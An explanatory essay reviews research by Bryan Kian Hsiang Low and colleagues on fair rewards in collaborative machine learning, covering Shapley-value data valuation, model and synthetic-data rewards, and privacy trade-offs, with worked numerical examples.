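# Bryan Kian Hsiang Low on incentives and fairness in collaborative machine learning

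## Before 2020: how to pay people for pooled data

Bryan Kian Hsiang Low is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works partly on collaborative machine learning, in which several data owners train a model together because none of them has enough data to train a good one alone. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2009, and many of the early papers listed in his NUS profile, *Bryan LOW Kian Hsiang*, are about robots, such as where a team of them should go to take measurements. According to NUS's *Assoc Prof Bryan Low*, he is now also the university's associate vice president for artificial intelligence, director of AI research at AI Singapore (the national AI programme) and deputy director of the NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute. His papers on incentives are joint work with first authors such as Rachael Hwee Ling Sim, Xinyi Xu and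 Sebastian Tay.

The group asks what would make the owner of data willing to share it. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a hospital with few patients that wants to predict how diabetes will progress. Its own records are too few and too alike to train a good model, but the combined records of several such hospitals might be enough. However, the hospital spent money to collect its records, and they give it part of its edge over its competitors. If it shares them, it loses that edge and its competitors get a better model. Farmers with a few sensors each, or property agencies with a few sales each, are in the same position. Sim and colleagues assume that none of them will share data without a guaranteed benefit, and that those with more valuable data will want a larger benefit.

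The papers use different terms, but their set-up is much the same. A *party* is a person or organisation that contributes data. A *mediator* is a trusted central body that collects the data, values it and hands out rewards. A *coalition* is any group of the parties, and the *grand coalition* is all of them. A *value function*, written v, assigns a number to each coalition's pooled data. For example, v1 is the value of party 1's data alone, and v12 is the value of the data of parties 1 and 2 together. The number could be the accuracy of a model that the mediator trains on the data, but the definition doesn't require this, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether it should be. Trust in the mediator is a large assumption, since a hospital that will not show its records to a rival must still show them to the mediator.

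Fairness here means only *collaborative fairness*, which requires that a more valuable contribution earn a more valuable reward. Most writing on fairness in machine learning is instead about whether a model treats demographic groups equally, for example whether it misses diabetes more often in women than in men. A scheme can reward every hospital exactly in line with its data and still produce a model that works badly for women. Collaborative fairness also means that a hospital with patchy records gets less, however much its patients need the better model.

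### The Shapley value

Sim and colleagues use an example in which v1 = 7, v2 = 5 and v12 = 8. The pool is worth less than 12 because the datasets overlap. How should the parties divide the 8?

The parties can't each take what their data is worth alone, because 7 and 5 make 12 and there are only 8 to hand out. Each could instead take what the pool would lose without its data. Party 1 would then take 3, because the pool would fall from 8 to 5 without it, and party 2 would take 1, because the pool would fall from 8 to 7. These shares add up to 4, so half of the value would go to neither party.

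Paying for stand-alone value amounts to treating every party as if it had joined first, and paying for the loss treats every party as if it had joined last. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the average over all the orders in which the parties could join. With two parties there are two orders:

- Party 1 joins, then party 2. Party 1 adds 7, and party 2 adds 8 − 7 = 1.
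- Party 2 joins, then party 1. Party 2 adds 5, and party 1 adds 8 − 5 = 3.

Party 1's average is φ1 = (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and party 2's is φ2 = (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which together make exactly 8. For n parties the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and B is the coalition of parties that come before party i in the order.

A party's Shapley value is higher when its data is rare among the other parties. Suppose three hospitals each have data worth 4 on its own. Hospitals A and B hold the same records, hospital C holds different ones, and any coalition with both kinds of record has a value of 8. C adds 4 whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is 4. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so they average 2 each. Sim and colleagues point out that this effect can also raise the value of a party with very little data, if no other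 party has similar data.

The case for the formula is a proof that only the Shapley value meets four conditions, which Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) set out in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. The parties divide the whole value among themselves. Two parties that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same, and a party that would add nothing to any coalition gets nothing. If the data serves two purposes, a party's value for both is the sum of its values for each. Anyone who dislikes the resulting division has to reject one of these conditions or choose a different v.

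### Data valuation in 2019

Two research groups applied this formula to training data in 2019. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both as pioneers and describes the approach as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, especially in healthcare.

One of the groups, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), named the approach Data Shapley. In *What is your data worth?*, they imagine 1,000 patients who supply their medical histories to train a classifier for heart disease, and ask how to compensate each of them. Their v is the performance of the trained model on a test set fixed in advance. A patient's value is therefore specific to the task, and it changes if the developer switches to another learning algorithm, scores the model differently or adds other patients. Ghorbani and Zou reject the usual shortcut, leave-one-out, which is the same as payment for the loss.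 In the example of the three hospitals, it would pay A and B nothing, because either can leave without harm as long as the other stays.

Ghorbani and Zou also tried the method on institutions, using data from UK Biobank, a large collection of British health records from 22 health centres. In a model that predicted colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its data made the model worse on average. They suspect that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the full dataset, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly. A negative value is useful for cleaning a dataset but awkward as a basis for payment, because taken literally it means Nottingham should pay for having taken part.

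Jia and colleagues used the formula to divide revenue. They were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the market passes the money back to the patients. Their main concern was computation. The exact formula needs v for every coalition, and each v requires training a model, so the 22 centres of UK Biobank would need about 4.2 million models. The standard alternative is to average over a random sample of joining orders, which for N contributors takes on the order of N² log N evaluations of v. Jia and colleagues found a method that needs on the order of N(log N)². Leaving constants aside, that is roughly 48,000 evaluations instead of 7 million for 1,000 contributors. The follow-up paper *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*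 (2019) gives an exact calculation for one simple kind of model, which labels a new case based on the most similar cases in the training data.

In the hospital's market, the model's buyers are not the people who supply the data, but hospitals that pool their records do both. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) designs a market for that case, in which every party pays for the improvement it gets and earns money for the improvement its data brings. The paper proposes using secure hardware, which decrypts the data only inside a sealed part of the processor, instead of a mediator that everyone must trust.

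Suppose that party 1 can reach 70% accuracy alone, party 2 can reach 50%, and the pooled data gives 80%. On entry, each party deposits the price of going from its own accuracy to 100%, which is 0.3 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2. Both receive the pooled model. The market keeps 0.1 from party 1 and 0.3 from party 2, matching their gains in accuracy, and refunds the rest. It then divides the 0.4 it kept according to Shapley values. For this division, v is the model's accuracy plus each coalition member's improvement, which gives party 1 about 58% of the money. On net, party 2 pays party 1 about 0.13.

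The odd-looking v is meant to deal with copying. Under the plain Shapley value, a party can gain by entering twice. If party 2 in the 7/5/8 example registers a second hospital with the same records, party 1's value falls from 5 to about 4.3, and party 2's two identities together collect about 3.7 instead of 3. In Ohrimenko and colleagues' market, the second identity has to pay for its own improvement, and in the example just given party 2's loss would grow from 0.13 to about 0.27. They tested this v on images of handwritten digits, with an honest party that held 0s and 8s and a copying party that held 2s and 8s. The two parties' shares stayed equal under the new v, but when v was plain accuracy, each replica raised the copier's combined share and lowered the honest party's.

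Ohrimenko and colleagues' general proof that copying data is never profitable is less reassuring than their experiment, because it assumes that a new piece of data adds at least as much to a large dataset as to a small one. Diminishing returns seem more likely when the parties' data overlap. They note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

### Validation sets and free copies

All of these methods measure a model by its accuracy on a validation set, a set of examples that somebody must choose and hold back from training. Sim and colleagues describe two private hospitals that pool data on diabetes. One cares most about accurate predictions for its female patients, the other about young patients. If the mediator fills the validation set with young patients, data about the young becomes valuable and the second hospital looks like the bigger contributor. No mix is neutral, and each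 hospital's patients in five years may differ from any mix chosen today.

Sim and colleagues call agreement on a validation set "often a tedious or even impossible process", but they support this with an example rather than evidence from real negotiations. They also concede that validation accuracy would be the better measure if the parties could agree. Ohrimenko and colleagues had already partly solved the problem. In the second version of their market, each party brings its own validation set and receives a model tuned to it. The tuning is designed to make the model poor at the other parties' tasks, so that no party gains by misdescribing what it wants.

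That arrangement still relies on money, which causes problems. Sim and colleagues doubt that hospitals or firms would have an obvious source of revenue for paying each other, and some that hold valuable data may lack the funds to join. This could happen in Ohrimenko and colleagues' market, where the party with the weakest model, which needs the pool most, has to deposit the most money. Chen (2020), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, also considers the exchange rate between data and money uncertain. Chen Zhiliang wrote this bachelor's dissertation at NUS in the academic year 2019/2020, with Low as his advisor. In his example, a government agency wants hospitals to pool brain scans to detect tumours, but the hospitals with good data fear that the others will free-ride. He proposes rewarding the hospitals with the model itself.

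The classical theory doesn't fit when the reward is a model. Chen gives the example of two parties with v1 = 1, v2 = 1 and v12 = 2, whose Shapley values are 1 and 1. If the 2 were a sum of money, that would be the natural split. If it is the quality of a model, each party gets a model no better than it could have built alone, so there was no point in pooling. Yet both could have had the model worth 2, because data and models are *freely replicable*, meaning that one party's reward takes nothing away from another's. One of the conditions that single out the Shapley value is that the rewards must add up to the value of the pool, and that condition has no justification here.

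Chen still uses the Shapley value as a measure of what each party contributed, but not as the amount each receives. Write r for a party's *reward value*, the quality of its reward on the scale of v. The only ceiling is that no single r may exceed the value of the whole pool. This change also affects the other concepts. In the classical theory, a division is stable if every coalition's rewards add up to at least what that coalition could produce alone. Suppose three parties are worth 1 each, 2 in any pair and 3 together, and each receives a model worth 1.5. Any two of them have rewards totaling 3 and could produce only 2, so the division passes the classical test. But those two could leave, pool their data and each get a copy of a model worth 2. Chen therefore requires every coalition to contain at least one party whose r is at least as high as that coalition's v, since one party's refusal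 to leave is enough to stop a breakaway.

He also wants the rewards to be proportional to the Shapley values, with the largest contributor receiving the best model. Depending on the datasets, either exactly one set of rewards meets both requirements or none does. If none does, the mediator must either give rewards out of proportion to the contributions or accept that some parties would do better to leave the group. The same conflict arises in the scheme that Sim and colleagues published in 2020, which rewards parties with models of different quality.

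## 2020: models of different quality as rewards

Sim and colleagues presented their scheme at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020. The mediator values every coalition's data, works out how good a model each party should get, and then trains a separate model of that quality for each party. The scheme involves no payments, and nobody has to choose a validation set.

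### Information gain

The paper values a coalition's data by *information gain*, the fall in uncertainty about a model's parameters after seeing the data, instead of by accuracy on a validation set. Before training, the mediator uses a probability distribution, called the prior, to describe what the parameters might be. Training narrows that distribution. The information gain is the distribution's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, before training minus its entropy afterward.

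A toy case, which is not in the paper but follows from its formula, shows how this behaves. Suppose the parties want to estimate a single number, the mean of some quantity. The prior is a bell curve with variance 1, and each measurement has a random error that also has variance 1. After n measurements the variance of the estimate is 1/(1 + n), and the information gain is

v = ½ ln(1 + n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One measurement is worth 0.35, four are worth 0.80 and nine are worth 1.15. The first measurement adds 0.35 and the tenth adds only 0.05.

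Sim and colleagues prove that diminishing returns of this kind hold whenever the parties' datasets are independent once the parameters are known. A party's data never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Extra data also never lowers a coalition's value, so no party can have a negative Shapley value, whereas the Nottingham health centre had one under Data Shapley.

The formula doesn't take into account the cases on which the parties will later use the model, so the hospital that cares about women and the hospital that cares about the young don't have to agree on test patients, although they still have to agree on a type of model and a prior. The formula also leaves out the results of the measurements. In the toy case, ten measurements are worth 1.20 whatever the readings were. For the regression models in the paper's experiments, once the mediator has fixed their settings,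 v depends on which patients a hospital has records of, but not on what it recorded about their disease. A hospital that got every outcome wrong would earn as much credit as a careful one. Sim and colleagues assume that the parties are honest.

They argue that reducing uncertainty about parameters improves predictions on average, whatever the query, because training takes weight away from implausible parameter values. They also compared the two ways of valuing data directly, by dividing datasets among parties in five ways and scoring each division against ten validation sets. The parties' shares of the value varied widely with the choice of validation set, and parties whose data looked unlike the set received the lowest shares. This supports their complaint about validation sets, but it is weaker support for information gain, which came close to the average of the validation-based shares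 most clearly on artificial data.

### Conditions for the rewards

The paper then lists seven conditions for the reward values:

- R1, non-negativity: no reward value is below zero.
- R2, feasibility: no party gets a model better than the one the pooled data can produce.
- R3, weak efficiency: at least one party gets that best model.
- R4, individual rationality: no party gets less than its own data would give it.
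- R5, fairness: the rewards have the four properties F1 to F4 below.
- R6, stability: in every coalition, the member with the largest Shapley value gets at least what that coalition could produce alone.
- R7, group welfare: the sum of all reward values is as large as possible.

R2 and R3 replace the classical requirement that the rewards add up to the value of the pool. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) adopt the same conditions in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* and explain why R3 is so weak. Requiring every party to get the best model would maximize group welfare but leave no room for fairness.

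Sim and colleagues treat stability as optional, and they don't expect to achieve group welfare in full. Their version of stability is stricter than Chen's, which allows any member of a coalition to be the one that refuses to leave. It is also much easier to check. Ten parties can form 1,023 coalitions, but the mediator needs only ten comparisons. For each party, it compares the party's reward with the value of the coalition of that party and everyone whose Shapley value is no higher.

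There are four fairness properties, of which F1 and F2 carry over from the conditions that single out the Shapley value:

- F1, uselessness: a party whose data adds nothing gets a reward worth nothing.
- F2, symmetry: parties that add the same get equally good models.
- F3, strict desirability: if one party adds at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to at least one, it gets a strictly better model.
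- F4, strict monotonicity: if a party's data becomes more valuable to some coalition and nothing else gets worse or changes without it, that party's reward goes up, provided the pool is worth more than its old reward.

F3 and F4 rule out basing each party's reward on its stand-alone value, because that reward would not rise if the party's data became more useful to the others. They also rule out basing the reward on how much value the group would lose if the party left, because that ignores what the party adds to smaller coalitions.

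### The reward rule

Shapley values have all four fairness properties, but using them as rewards usually leaves nobody with the best model. Sim and colleagues, like Chen, first scale the values up until the largest contributor gets it. In the example with v1 = 7, v2 = 5 and v12 = 8, the Shapley values are 5 and 3. Multiplying both by 8/5 gives party 1 a model worth 8 and party 2 a model worth 4.8. But party 2 could build a model worth 5 from its own data, so it would be better off staying out.

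Diminishing returns cause the trouble, because they pull party 2's Shapley value well below what its data is worth alone. Sim and colleagues therefore loosen the link between Shapley values and rewards with a setting called ρ (rho), between 0 and 1:

rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v(all)

Here φ* is the largest Shapley value and v(all) is the value of all parties' combined data. At ρ = 1 the rewards are proportional to the Shapley values. A smaller ρ brings the other parties' rewards closer to the largest reward without changing their order.

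| ρ | Party 1's reward | Party 2's reward | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Individual rationality holds for party i as long as ρ is at most

ln(vᵢ/v(all)) / ln(φᵢ/φ*)

and the mediator has to respect the lowest such limit among the parties. For party 2 it is ln(5/8)/ln(3/5), or about 0.92. The party with the largest Shapley value sets no limit, because it gets the best model anyway.

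The threshold for stability has the same form, with vᵢ replaced by the value of the coalition of party i and everyone ranked no higher. That coalition's data is worth at least as much as party i's alone, so the stability threshold is never above the other threshold. Suppose party 1's data is worth 12 alone and parties 2 and 3 have data worth 8 each. Parties 2 and 3 hold different records, so their combined data is worth 16. Party 1's data combined with either of theirs is worth 15, and all three parties' data is worth 18. The Shapley values are 7, 5.5 and 5.5. At ρ = 1, parties 2 and 3 each get a model worth about 14.1, far more than the 8 each could reach alone, but they could leave together and each have a model worth 16. To keep them, ρ must be about 0.49 or lower.

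At ρ = 0 every party gets the best model, so group welfare is at its maximum. This is unfair by the paper's definition, because a party that contributed an empty dataset gets the same model as the largest contributor. Any ρ above 0 counts as fair, even ρ = 0.01, which would give party 2 in the table 7.96 out of 8. The four properties control the order of the rewards but put little limit on the gaps between them.

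The conditions also don't cover competition between the parties, although the paper begins with data owners who fear losing their edge. Individual rationality compares a party's reward only with what it could build alone. By that test, party 1 should join at any ρ, since it goes from 7 to 8. But if party 2 is a rival, party 1 will also care about its lead, which is 2 before they pool their data. The lead grows to 3 at ρ = 0.92, shrinks to 1.8 at ρ = 0.5 and disappears at ρ = 0. Sim and colleagues do say that the larger contributors have to be "altruistic" when ρ is small, but they mean only that these parties gain less than the others when ρ is reduced.

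### Adding noise to the data

The mediator now has to produce a model worth, say, exactly 6.2. Sim and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the training data. Finding a suitable subset of the pooled data instead would be difficult, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every record and perhaps none of them has the right value. When the mediator trains party i's model, it leaves party i's own data unchanged and adds noise to the outputs in everyone else's data. The outputs are the quantities the model should predict, such as the progress of a patient's diabetes. The model is worth v(all) with no noise and vᵢ with unlimited noise, which makes the other parties' data useless. A search algorithm finds the noise variance that gives the chosen reward value.

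Because no noise is added to party i's own records, the party cannot improve the model by training on them again, and noise cannot reduce the value of its reward below vᵢ. In the 7/5/8 example, the mediator therefore couldn't deliver the model worth 4.8 even if party 2 were willing to take it.

Estimating a mean illustrates the whole procedure, though this example is also not from the paper. Party 1 has four measurements and party 2 has one.

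1. The information gains are v1 = ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80, v2 = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 and v12 = ½ ln 6 ≈ 0.90.
2. The Shapley values are about 0.68 and 0.22.
3. At ρ = 0.5, party 1 gets the full 0.90 and party 2 is due (0.22/0.68)^0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51.
4. The mediator adds noise of variance η to party 1's four measurements, which makes party 2's estimate worth ½ ln(2 + 4/(1 + η)). This equals 0.51 when η is about 4.2.

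Party 1's four measurements now give party 2 about as much information as 0.77 of a clean measurement. Party 2 contributed one measurement and ends up with the equivalent of 1.77, while party 1 contributed four and ends up with five.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, point out a drawback of the noise that doesn't appear in the toy case, which is that two random draws with the same variance can give models that differ in how closely they resemble the grand coalition's model. With an unlucky draw, more noise can even raise the measured value of a reward.

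### Experiments

The first test used the Friedman function, a standard artificial formula with six inputs, one of which has no effect on the output. Three parties each had 250 data points, with party 1's covering the full range of the first input, party 2's only the lower half and party 3's only the upper half. Their Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78. These add up to the value of the pool, so the best model was worth about 94.6, and at ρ = 1 the rule gives parties 2 and 3 models worth about 80.0 and 84.2. Even at ρ = 1, all three did better than they would have alone. But parties 2 and 3 had complementary data and could have done better as a pair, so the grand coalition became stable only at a lower ρ. As Sim and colleagues reduced ρ, parties 2 and 3 received models with higher information gain and better predictions.

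They then used two real datasets, one on the progress of diabetes in 442 patients and one on the value of 20,640 Californian houses. For the houses, they trained a neural network on 60% of the data, which stood in for public records, and used the three parties' data only to retrain its last layer. To imitate parties with different customers or patients, they partly sorted the training data by a randomly chosen feature, such as age, and cut it into three blocks of random size. They repeated this for many divisions of the data. They also ran a test on the Friedman function with ten parties, where they estimated Shapley values from 3,000 sampled joining orders.

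Sim and colleagues scored predictions by how much probability a model gave to the true outcomes in a test set, which penalized confident mistakes the most. Most parties got better predictions than they would have from their own data alone, and parties with larger Shapley values generally got better models. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 helped the smaller contributors. With ten parties and ρ = 0.5, most got predictions close to the best available, perhaps because a model could predict well without all the data. For such cases, they suggest a larger ρ so that the rewards differ more.

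On the diabetes and housing data, however, predictions got worse about 15% of the time. This figure counts only cases in which the rewards met individual rationality, which guarantees each party a model with at least as much information gain as its own. A hospital that joins because of this guarantee can therefore still end up with worse predictions. Some small contributors also got better predictions than the largest one. Sim and colleagues suggest that this may be due to chance, but they also looked for causes.

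A badly chosen model can weaken the link between information gain and predictive accuracy. On the diabetes data at ρ = 0.5, predictions improved in 631 of a possible 750 cases with a suitable model and in only 388 with an unsuitable one. The parties cannot detect this problem from information gain, because it measures how certain a model has become, and a model of the wrong type can become very certain. The link also weakens when the prior is already accurate or when each party has plenty of data. The paper argues that parties with plenty of data would have little reason to collaborate. That is reasonable, but the parties would still have to choose a model without an agreed set of test cases.

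All of these parties were slices of a single dataset, and the models were Bayesian regression models, for which information gain is fairly easy to calculate. The experiments show that the mediator can meet its targets and that better reward models usually predict more accurately. They don't show whether real hospitals or firms would accept such an arrangement.

### Is it wasteful to hand out worse models?

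A model can be copied for free, so the mediator could give every party a reward worth v(all), and any smaller reward withholds value unnecessarily. At ρ = 0.5 in the 7/5/8 example, party 2 goes without 1.8 units of value, and nobody else receives them. If the parties are hospitals, the patients of the smaller ones are worse off. In their 2024 paper, Sim and colleagues list as one ethical concern about their work that a weaker party "will be denied the best model reward" for the sake of fairness. They reply that the mediator can choose a smaller ρ.

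The main defence of rewarding parties with models of different quality, which goes back to the 2020 paper, is that a self-interested party has little reason to contribute much if it expects the same model whatever it contributes. On this view, giving everyone the best model was never really possible, because the parties would not have contributed the data needed to train it.

The 2020 paper assumes this behaviour instead of deriving it. It takes the datasets as given, so no party decides how much data to collect. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) models that decision and shows that under a naive sharing scheme, parties free-ride until the benefits of sharing are gone. Giving each party a model whose accuracy depends on its contribution prevents this without payments.

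*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Low co-wrote, reaches a more mixed result. It assumes that each party pays some cost per unit of data and that the mediator wants the most accurate pooled model. If the mediator can see the costs, it does best by giving everyone the best model. In return, it can demand a fixed amount of data from each party, up to the point where that party gains nothing by joining, so it has no need to degrade anyone's model. If the costs are private, a party with low costs could claim high ones in order to contribute less. The mediator then has to give larger contributors models at least as good as those of smaller ones, and give the parties with the lowest costs the best model. Identical terms for everyone can still be optimal, and this becomes more likely as high-cost parties become more common.

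So degraded models are sometimes necessary, but only where the mediator cannot check what data costs its owners. Wang and colleagues also derive two properties that the 2020 paper required: larger contributors do at least as well as smaller ones, and someone gets the best model. Their result does not single out the Shapley value or any particular ρ.

Sim and colleagues let the parties choose ρ. The parties might agree on a low ρ if they want a larger total benefit or don't yet know how their contributions compare. Once they know, the largest contributor has a reason to hold out for a high ρ if the others are its competitors, while everyone else gains from a low one. Agreeing beforehand would be easier, but nobody can calculate the thresholds for individual rationality and stability until the data has been valued. The parties could still commit in advance to a rule, such as using the highest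 ρ that keeps the grand coalition stable.

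## 2021 to 2024: synthetic data, privacy and rewards during training

Tay, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* that the trained models given as rewards in the 2020 scheme are inflexible. A hospital that receives a model of how diabetes progresses cannot use it to predict kidney disease. If a better type of model comes out later, the hospital cannot train one on the pooled data without starting the collaboration again. They propose rewarding the parties with synthetic data instead, meaning artificial records that resemble the real ones. Each party adds these to its own data and trains whatever model it wants.

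### Payment in synthetic data

The parties send their data to the mediator, which pools it and trains a generative model to produce new records like those in the pool. The mediator uses the model to make a large synthetic dataset, G, and gives each party some of the points in G.

Since the parties may have different tasks in mind, information gain about one model's parameters is no longer a suitable measure of value. Tay and colleagues instead measure how closely a dataset resembles all the available data, which they call the reference set, T. It consists of the pool and G together. Their measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). To compare two distributions, take some function of the records and find the difference between its averages under the two. The MMD is the largest such difference over a whole class of functions. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two records are,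 determines the class. Subtracting the squared MMD from a constant gives

v(S) = 2 × (average similarity between S and T) − (average similarity within S)

where the second average covers all pairs of records in S, including each record paired with itself. The first term favours typical records and the second penalizes repetition.

Suppose there are two kinds of record, A and B, and the similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. If T is half A and half B, a dataset of only As is worth 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, and an even mix is worth 2 × ½ − ½ = ½. With a more realistic kernel, larger datasets also tend to score higher, because each record's perfect similarity to itself counts for less.

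Tay and colleagues assume that T resembles the true population. If one large hospital supplies most of the pool and T is 90% A, a dataset of only As is worth 0.8 and a dataset of only Bs is worth −0.8, even though the group may know least about the B patients. The parties no longer have to agree on a validation set, but the largest contributor's data in effect serves as one.

Negative values are also a practical problem because the mediator will need to take logarithms. Ideally, v would also be monotone, meaning that extra records never lower it. This fails even in the toy case where T has equal numbers of As and Bs. Adding a second A to a dataset of one A and one B reduces its value from 0.50 to 0.44.

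A suitable kernel can rule out either problem. The value v is guaranteed to be non-negative if all records are similar enough to each other, and monotone if different records are dissimilar enough. Tay and colleagues prove that no kernel meets both conditions for a dataset smaller than about half of T. For 100 records out of 1,000, the conditions require similarities of at least 0.0045 and at most 0.0001 respectively, on a scale where a record's similarity to itself is 1. Neither condition is necessary, so a kernel that fails one might still avoid both problems in practice. Tay and colleagues prioritize non-negative values and accept that v is only roughly monotone. In their experiments, about 76% of the synthetic points that the mediator added to a dataset raised its value.

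### Choosing the rewards

The reward value now measures a party's own data and its synthetic data together. The rule is

rᵢ = max{vᵢ, (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v*}

This is the 2020 rule with two changes. A party keeps its own data, so its reward cannot be worth less than vᵢ. The largest reward is v* instead of v(all), because a party's data combined with G can be worth more than the pool.

The floor of vᵢ guarantees individual rationality but can undermine fairness, since a party raised to the floor may receive the same reward as one that contributed more. The mediator therefore looks for values of ρ and v* that make the floor unnecessary. For every party, (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v* must be at least vᵢ and at most the value of the party's data plus all of G. Taking logarithms makes these limits linear in ρ and log v*, so the mediator can use a linear program to find the pair that maximizes log v* plus a weighted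 ρ. To make the grand coalition stable as well, the mediator raises the lower limits to the coalition values from the 2020 scheme. If no pair satisfies all the limits, it can generate more synthetic data.

In the 7/5/8 example, suppose that all of G would bring party 1 up to 8.2 and party 2 up to 8. The program sets v* to 8.2 and ρ to about 0.97, the highest value that party 2's lower limit allows. Party 2's reward is then worth exactly 5, so it receives no synthetic data. Because the program's objective favors a high ρ, some party is always at its lower limit when ρ is below 1. Tay and colleagues note that the mediator could reduce ρ to increase group welfare, and it would probably have to do so to get party 2 to join.

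The mediator then builds each party's reward one point at a time. It calculates how much each remaining point in G would add to the value of the party's data, rescales these gains to between 0 and 1, and draws a point with probability proportional to exp(β × gain). It stops when the party reaches its reward value. All points are equally likely to be drawn at β = 0, while at β = 8 the most useful point is about 3,000 times as likely as the least useful. A high β therefore gives a party fewer points, but they are less like the data it already has and bring its data closer to the reference set.

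Tay and colleagues tested the scheme with five simulated parties. The data included European credit card transactions and, as stand-ins for medical scans, two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In one split of the data, each party specialized in different classes. In the other, two parties had an even mix of all classes and three had data mostly from a subset of classes. Each party trained a classifier on its real and synthetic data. The table shows how strongly the classifiers' accuracy on new real data correlated with the parties' Shapley values.

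| Dataset | Each party specialized | Two parties had all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.523 | 0.791 |
| MNIST | 0.459 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.174 | 0.835 |

All six correlations are positive, but with only five parties a correlation of 0.174 is hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations also don't isolate the effect of the rewards, because a party with an even mix of classes would probably have had a better classifier than the others even if nobody had received synthetic data.

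### Combining models with money

Like the 2020 scheme, this one withholds rewards that could be given for free. In *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022) avoid this when the parties have money. Every party gets the best model, and party i also gets a payment of nφᵢ − v(all), where n is the number of parties. The payment is negative for parties with below-average Shapley values, so they pay the others. In the 7/5/8 example, party 2 pays party 1 two units, which leaves party 1 with 10 and party 2 with 6, counting the model. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no other rule meets their four conditions: the payments sum to zero, equal contributors get equal payments, the payments for a sum of two value functions equal the sum of the payments for each, and a party that contributes nothing pays the model's full value.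 A party that cannot afford its payment takes a worse model instead. In their experiments, even parties with no budget got better models by joining if their data was valuable. The rule depends on a fixed exchange rate between model quality and money, a rate Chen had considered uncertain. In *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since combined the two kinds of reward for parties that share models without revealing how the models work.

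### Letting each party choose its privacy

Tay and colleagues consider synthetic data less likely than real data to break privacy rules, but their mediator still sees every raw record. In Sim and colleagues' *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, the parties keep their records and send only noisy summaries.

For some models, a short summary contains all the information in a dataset about the model's parameters. To estimate a mean, for example, the mediator needs only the sum and count of the measurements. For linear regression, it needs sums of products of the inputs and outputs. The mediator can add up the parties' summaries to get the summary of the pooled data.

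An exact summary can still give away facts about individuals, so each party adds random noise to achieve *differential privacy*. This means that the output would be almost equally likely if any one record were different. In the basic definition, replacing a record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 10% for ε = 0.1. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Sim and colleagues use a variant, Rényi differential privacy, that limits a kind of average of this factor instead of its maximum. The noise has variance

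λΔ²/(2ε)

where Δ is the most that one record can change the summary and λ is a setting that all parties share. Each party chooses its own ε, and halving it doubles the variance. The guarantee protects single records, such as one patient's, and not a hospital's dataset as a whole.

The mediator values the noisy summaries by *Bayesian surprise*, which is how far they move its beliefs about the parameters away from the prior. This is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before seeing the summaries. The average Bayesian surprise over all the summaries that could have arrived equals the information gain. Unlike the information gain in the 2020 experiments, Bayesian surprise depends on the data the parties recorded, including the outcomes.

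Stronger privacy lowers this value on average. A party can turn a summary with weak privacy into one with strong privacy by adding more noise. The extra noise is independent of the parameters, so it adds no information about them and hides some of what was there. The proof also covers every coalition that includes the party. A particular draw of the noise can still increase the surprise by chance.

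The earlier example of estimating a mean shows how one party's noise affects both parties. (The example ignores the requirement that measurements have a known range, without which Δ would be infinite.) Party 1 has four measurements, worth 0.80, and party 2 has one, worth 0.35. If party 1 adds noise of variance 12 to its sum, its four measurements give the mediator only as much information as one clean measurement. The parties now count as equal contributors, so both receive the best model, which is worth 0.55 on average instead of 0.90. At ρ = 0.5, party 2 would have received 0.51 without the noise, so it gains slightly even though the pool has become less informative.

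Party 1 gets a model worth 0.55, but could have built one worth 0.80 from its own clean data. The scheme guarantees only that a party does at least as well as it would with its *noisy* summary alone. That is enough for a hospital that would want differential privacy even when working alone, for example to stop its own doctors from inferring facts about particular patients. Other parties could be better off staying out. The mediator could fix this by sending each party the others' noisy summaries to combine with its own clean data. Sim and colleagues reject that option because a party that submitted false data could then leave the false data out of its own model.

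Whether the lower reward is fair depends on why a party wants privacy. Sim and colleagues argue that parties would otherwise ask for more privacy than they need, out of caution or convenience, and make the model worse for everyone. That argument is weaker for a hospital that is legally required to use a small ε. A hospital can also get a better model by choosing a larger ε, but its patients bear the loss of privacy. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that parties may sacrifice privacy for better rewards, and suggest that the mediator set a maximum ε.

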